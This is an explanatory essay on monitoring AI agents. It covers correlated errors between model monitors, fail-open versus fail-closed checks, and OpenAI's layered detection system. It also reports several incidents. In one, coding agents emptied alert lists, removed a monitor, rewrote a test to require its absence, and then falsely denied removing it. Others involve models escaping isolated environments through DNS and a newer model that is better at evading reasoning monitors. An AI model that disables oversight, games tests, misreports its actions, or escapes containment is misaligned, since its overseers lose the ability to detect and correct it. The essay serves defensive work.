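The best measurements of how often AI models make the same mistakes come from exam questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. On the 71-model leaderboard, the models matched 60% of the time, while random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On the 349-model leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

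Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because many questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs also tended to fail on the same inputs. But shared errors are a problem for monitors whatever their cause, since a harmful action that looks routine may fool both monitors.

More accurate models make more similar errors. On the smaller leaderboard, the regression implies that when two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their errors matched about 13 percentage points more often than those of two average models. Sharing a company added only about 2 points. On the larger leaderboard, the same gain in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company about 7 and a shared base architecture about 8. A developer who uses a rival's best model as a monitor therefore gains some independence by switching companies but loses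 some because both models are strong.

Models sold under different brands may also be the same model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on over 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Switching to a different architecture might not add much diversity. The paper warns that people are handing more oversight to AI as models' mistakes get harder to spot, while those mistakes are also growing more alike.

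*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that AI models also make similar errors in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. If three forecasters make errors of similar size, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by 42% when the errors are independent, but by only 8% when the correlation is 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people, but that range comes from earlier research rather than from people answering the same questions, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

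In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors, although weaker models outvoting a stronger one could also produce it. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote doesn't identify which one.

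A monitoring team can investigate whenever any one monitor raises an alarm, without waiting for the others to agree. This lets the team act on problems that only one monitor detects, but it also produces more false alarms, as one-out-of-two voting does in a chemical plant.

A monitor's job is similar to marking another model's answers, which Kim and colleagues also tested. They used the strongest model from each company to mark the others, treating its own answers as correct. These judges gave weaker models too much credit, especially models from their own company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They gave more accurate models too little credit because they could not recognise right answers to questions they got wrong themselves. A cheap monitor watching a stronger agent may have the same difficulty.

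None of these studies tested monitors on agents that were doing something harmful. Their results on exams, forecasts and marking give good reason to doubt that two language models will fail independently, but they don't measure how much the errors of a particular pair of monitors would overlap.

### What is a second monitor worth?

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 bad actions and each of two monitors misses 10% of them. If the monitors fail independently, the second will miss 10 of the 100 actions that the first misses, so 1% of the bad actions get past both. If the second instead misses 50 of those 100, 5% get past both. The second monitor still halves the number of missed actions, but a safety case based on independence would understate the risk by a factor of five.

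The second monitor's score doesn't show this, because it misses 100 actions out of 1,000 in either case. The developer has to run both monitors on the same bad actions and count the ones that both miss. As with Salem's shunt coil, a less reliable second device may be the better choice. A monitor that missed 30% of bad actions, but independently of the first, would reduce the joint misses to 3%.

These figures treat the bad actions as a random sample. A stuck valve does not search for the fault that its backup shares, whereas an agent could learn which actions go unnoticed and favour them. Two monitors that jointly miss 5% of a test set might then miss far more of what the agent actually does. Different kinds of monitor are the main defence, though each still has something in common with the first:

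| Second monitor | Why it may notice different things | What it may still share with a first AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | Different developers and training methods | Public training data, the same transcript, and the tendency of strong models to err alike |
| A probe, or small classifier, that reads the agent's internal activity | It does not depend on what the agent writes | The labelled examples that taught both monitors what misbehaviour looks like |
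| Fixed rules about network traffic or file access | An agent cannot persuade a rule | The logs, and the assumptions of the people who wrote the rules |
| A human reviewer | Knowledge of the company and the task | The first monitor's choice of cases to forward, and the alert channel |

Probes add almost nothing to the cost of running an agent because they read activity its model has already computed. A text monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double that cost. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes research in which combining probes with a text classifier reduced both cost and errors. That research studied people misusing a model, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that misbehave on their own.

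Simple rules work best where the line between allowed and forbidden behavior is clear. In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. It used DNS queries, which computers normally send to look up internet addresses, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. A rule could trigger an alarm on any outside traffic from that environment, whatever the model intended. Such a rule would be less useful against an agent that misled its user with tools it was allowed to use.

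Human review adds the most knowledge but is often the least independent. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases can correct the monitor's false alarms, but not its misses. Sending reviewers a small random sample of unflagged cases too would give them a chance to find some of the misses.

### Should a broken check let actions through?

A software check can break as well as make mistakes. If a fail-open check breaks, it lets actions through. A fail-closed check blocks them.

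Companies that sell online services have a strong reason to prefer checks that fail open, because customers notice outages. A fail-closed check that works 99.9% of the time will stop the service for about 9 hours a year, and five such checks in a row will stop it for about 44 hours if they fail at different times. When a fail-open check breaks, the service keeps running, so customers don't notice and the company may never learn what got through.

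Google Cloud suffered a worldwide outage of this kind on 12 June 2025. According to Google's incident report, Service Control checks incoming requests against customers' permissions, quotas and other policies. In late May, engineers had added code for a new quota check without proper error handling. The code caused no harm until 12 June, when a new policy with blank fields entered the system. Google's databases copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in region after region. Each region had its own copy of Service Control, but all the copies ran the same code on the same data.

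Engineers found the cause within about ten minutes and began switching off the new code. One large region still took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting copies overloaded a database. Google's public status page also depended on the failed infrastructure, so the first notice to customers appeared about an hour late. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it in the same outage.

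Google promised to separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that requests would still go through if a check failed. This is sensible for a quota, because a customer who exceeds a limit for an hour uses only a little extra computing power, while blocking everyone stops thousands of businesses. Failing open would be a poor default for a check on who may read a hospital's records.

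### What would fail-open mean for a safety monitor?

If a monitor breaks for reasons unrelated to the agent, failing open does little harm. For example, a monitor that misses 10% of bad actions when it is working and is down 0.1% of the time would miss 10.09% overall.

But as with the network link for a stop command, the emergency itself may cause the monitor to fail, because the monitor reads the agent's output. An unusual transcript could crash the monitor, just as blank fields crashed Google's checker. A runaway agent that starts hundreds of copies of itself might overload the monitor, and an agent with enough access might switch it off. In each case, a monitor that fails open would leave the agent running unmonitored when the company most needed to monitor it.

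Failing closed has its own dangers. If one monitor watches every agent that a company runs, a single bug could halt them all, some halfway through changing a database and others while a hospital was relying on them. Frequent false stops would also encourage staff to bypass the monitor. A better default depends on what the agent is about to do:

| What the agent is about to do | A reasonable response while the monitor is down |
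|---|---|
| Draft text or read files it already has permission to use | Continue for a few minutes and record everything for later review |
| Change data that staff can easily restore | Finish the current batch, then wait |
| Send money, delete backups or change permissions | Wait for the monitor or a person |
| Start another agent or service | Wait, because the new one would also run without a monitor |
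| Keep an essential service running | Hand over to a tested fallback or to staff |

A program outside the agent has to enforce these limits. Unlike Fukushima's pipe-break circuit, the program also needs separate signals for "the monitor found a problem" and "the monitor has stopped responding". A company can then stop an agent at once when the monitor reports sabotage, but let it work for a short, limited period when the monitor stops responding.

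### Agents that switched off their monitors

In October 2026, OpenAI published two cases in which agents weakened the monitoring while doing ordinary engineering work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes both.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent to build test tasks from employee feedback on Slack and told it not to post anything there. The monitor on this work then stalled. The agent first concluded that the ban on posting did not cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed its decision, and the subagent emptied the alert recipient lists and allowed results to be saved only if alerts were suppressed. The monitor went on recording problems, but nobody received an alert.

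In the other case, a user asked an agent to copy part of a program from a reference version. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When the first agent passed the work to a subagent, it weakened that instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both the first agent and the subagent took this as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced an automatic test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked the first agent whether it had removed the monitor, it wrongly answered no.

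The second agent was not a reliable safeguard in either case. In one, it objected but then carried out the instruction. In the other, it accepted the same loose reading as its partner. The automatic test gave no independent protection, because the agents that removed the monitor could also edit the test.

Neither run stopped automatically, so the arrangement was fail-open in practice. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases of monitored agents starting new deployments with monitoring turned off. OpenAI has since set its automatic reviewer of coding work to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work and to automatically terminate any workload that falls short.

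Terminating agents when monitoring is missing would be a de-energize-to-trip design. It would help most if the agents could not edit the program that checks for monitoring, and if that program also checked that alerts reach someone. In the Slack case, the monitor was still running, so checking only for its presence would not have revealed the problem.

### How OpenAI's layers fit together

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out the company's current system. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes four layers:

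1. Probes scan the model's internal activity. They are sensitive enough to produce some false alarms, and a random 5% of what they pass goes on to the next layer anyway.
2. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent examines flagged cases in more detail and can run code to check the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the conversation with network logs and other outside records, then decides whether to alert a person.

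Training runs for the most advanced models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

With four layers of monitoring, each layer after the first mostly sees what the previous one passed on, so a problem missed early is unlikely to be caught later. If the first three layers catch 95%, 90% and 95% of the bad behaviour that reaches them, together they catch about 81%, which is less than any one of them would catch alone. The random sample recovers only a little of what the probes miss, but it is valuable for showing what kinds of bad behaviour they miss.

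Like a trip system in which every channel must agree, the arrangement produces fewer false alarms but some extra misses. It also saves computing power. The network logs could provide a more independent view of the agent, but they are checked only after an earlier layer has raised suspicion. A simple rule applied directly to the logs could raise an alarm without depending on the earlier layers.

Adding layers of monitoring doesn't help with work that none of them covers. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active during the July 2026 tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, according to Diario TI. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system now covers all internal Codex traffic, and every evaluation and reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's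 Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), an external test of an earlier version, found gaps in its coverage.

OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the system. The September escape is better evidence because the monitors caught it live, flagging it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

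### What happens if nobody answers the alarm?

Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically, but others need a person to respond. Diario TI reports that, because of false alarms, OpenAI doesn't page staff around the clock for every alert. Only alerts about training its most advanced models can page staff at night. Alerts about other work page staff only during working hours, except for internal Codex traffic, where paging is switched off.

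OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody clears a critical alert within 30 minutes, instead of letting the agent continue. This would make false alarms more disruptive. If a workload produced two false critical alerts a night and no one was on duty, it would stop twice a night. OpenAI would have to reduce the false alarms, pay people to answer them, or accept the stops.

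The monitoring of training runs is asynchronous, so the work continues while a monitor examines it. This saves time but leaves a gap between a bad action and the response. OpenAI also leaves a model's training reward unchanged when a monitor flags the model. NDTV Profit explains that a model penalised for revealing misconduct in its reasoning may learn to hide that reasoning while continuing the misconduct. The monitor would then become less useful while appearing to find fewer problems.

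A developer can follow this policy and still block dangerous actions, because blocking an action is separate from setting the model's reward. For example, a gate can stop a model from deleting a backup, and the developer can leave that block out of the training signal. The separation is imperfect, because the model may still learn from the failed attempt if the block makes its task harder to complete.

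Unlike its internal version, OpenAI's version for outside customers does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can send alerts to their own security teams. A customer who has not set up those alerts has one fewer layer than OpenAI has internally.

### What needs retesting after an upgrade?

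A monitor's test results apply only to that monitor paired with the model it watched in the test. Replacing either one can change how much gets past the monitor, even if the replacement is better by itself.

A new agent may be harder to monitor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning. An unchanged monitor approved for the older model might therefore miss more of the newer one's misbehaviour. Probes need particular attention because developers train them on the internal activity of a specific model, and a new model may represent the same idea differently.

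OpenAI is moving towards checking internal Codex use and its most advanced training runs at least every 30 minutes. If a new model works twice as fast, it can do twice as much between checks, so an interval that was short enough for its predecessor may be too long. The same monitor may also have twice as much material to read.

OpenAI tests for some of this. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The chapter covers both ordinary use and attempts to evade the monitor, and includes an outside evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes testing monitorability both during training and before release.

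The tests can go out of date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so a monitor could score well on behaviour that never occurs in service. OpenAI also uses auditing agents that change tasks and environments to provoke misbehaviour, then checks whether its safeguards would catch it. This is better suited to testing after an upgrade than repeating a fixed list of cases.

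A monitor could detect fewer cases if a developer replaces its underlying model but keeps the same instructions. Diario TI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this advantage came from instructions it had tuned for Sol. Diario TI adds that OpenAI did not publish the detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how much performance might be lost by changing the model.

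Replacing one monitor with a better one may barely improve the pair if the new monitor shares more of the other's blind spots. In the earlier example, each of two monitors missed 10% of bad actions and the pair missed 5%. Suppose the developer replaces the first with a stronger model that misses only 6%, but this model is so similar to the second that the second also misses 80% of the bad actions it misses. The pair now misses 4.8%, only slightly less than before, although the new monitor misses 40% fewer bad actions than the one it replaced.

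| What changes | What the developer should test again |
|---|---|
| The model being watched | Evasion, the probes, the interval between checks and the monitor's capacity |
| The monitor's model or instructions | Misses, false alarms and the cases that it misses together with the other monitors |
| The agent's tools or permissions | Whether the monitor sees the new actions, and which ones must wait if it is down |
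| The program that runs the agent | Whether every deployment still has a monitor and every alert still reaches someone |

The most useful test for the last row is to plant a harmless example of a bad action and check the whole chain from the monitor to a person, who has to acknowledge the alert. After the agents emptied the alert lists in the Slack case, a test of the monitor alone would have passed, but no one would have acknowledged an alert about a planted action. Testers should keep these tests where agents can't edit them, and vary them enough that an agent can't easily learn to recognise them.

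A developer can also run the old and new monitors side by side for a few weeks and have people examine the cases where the monitors disagree. This shows what the replacement would lose and gain. It can't show what both monitors miss, so the planted actions should include kinds of misbehaviour that neither has caught before.
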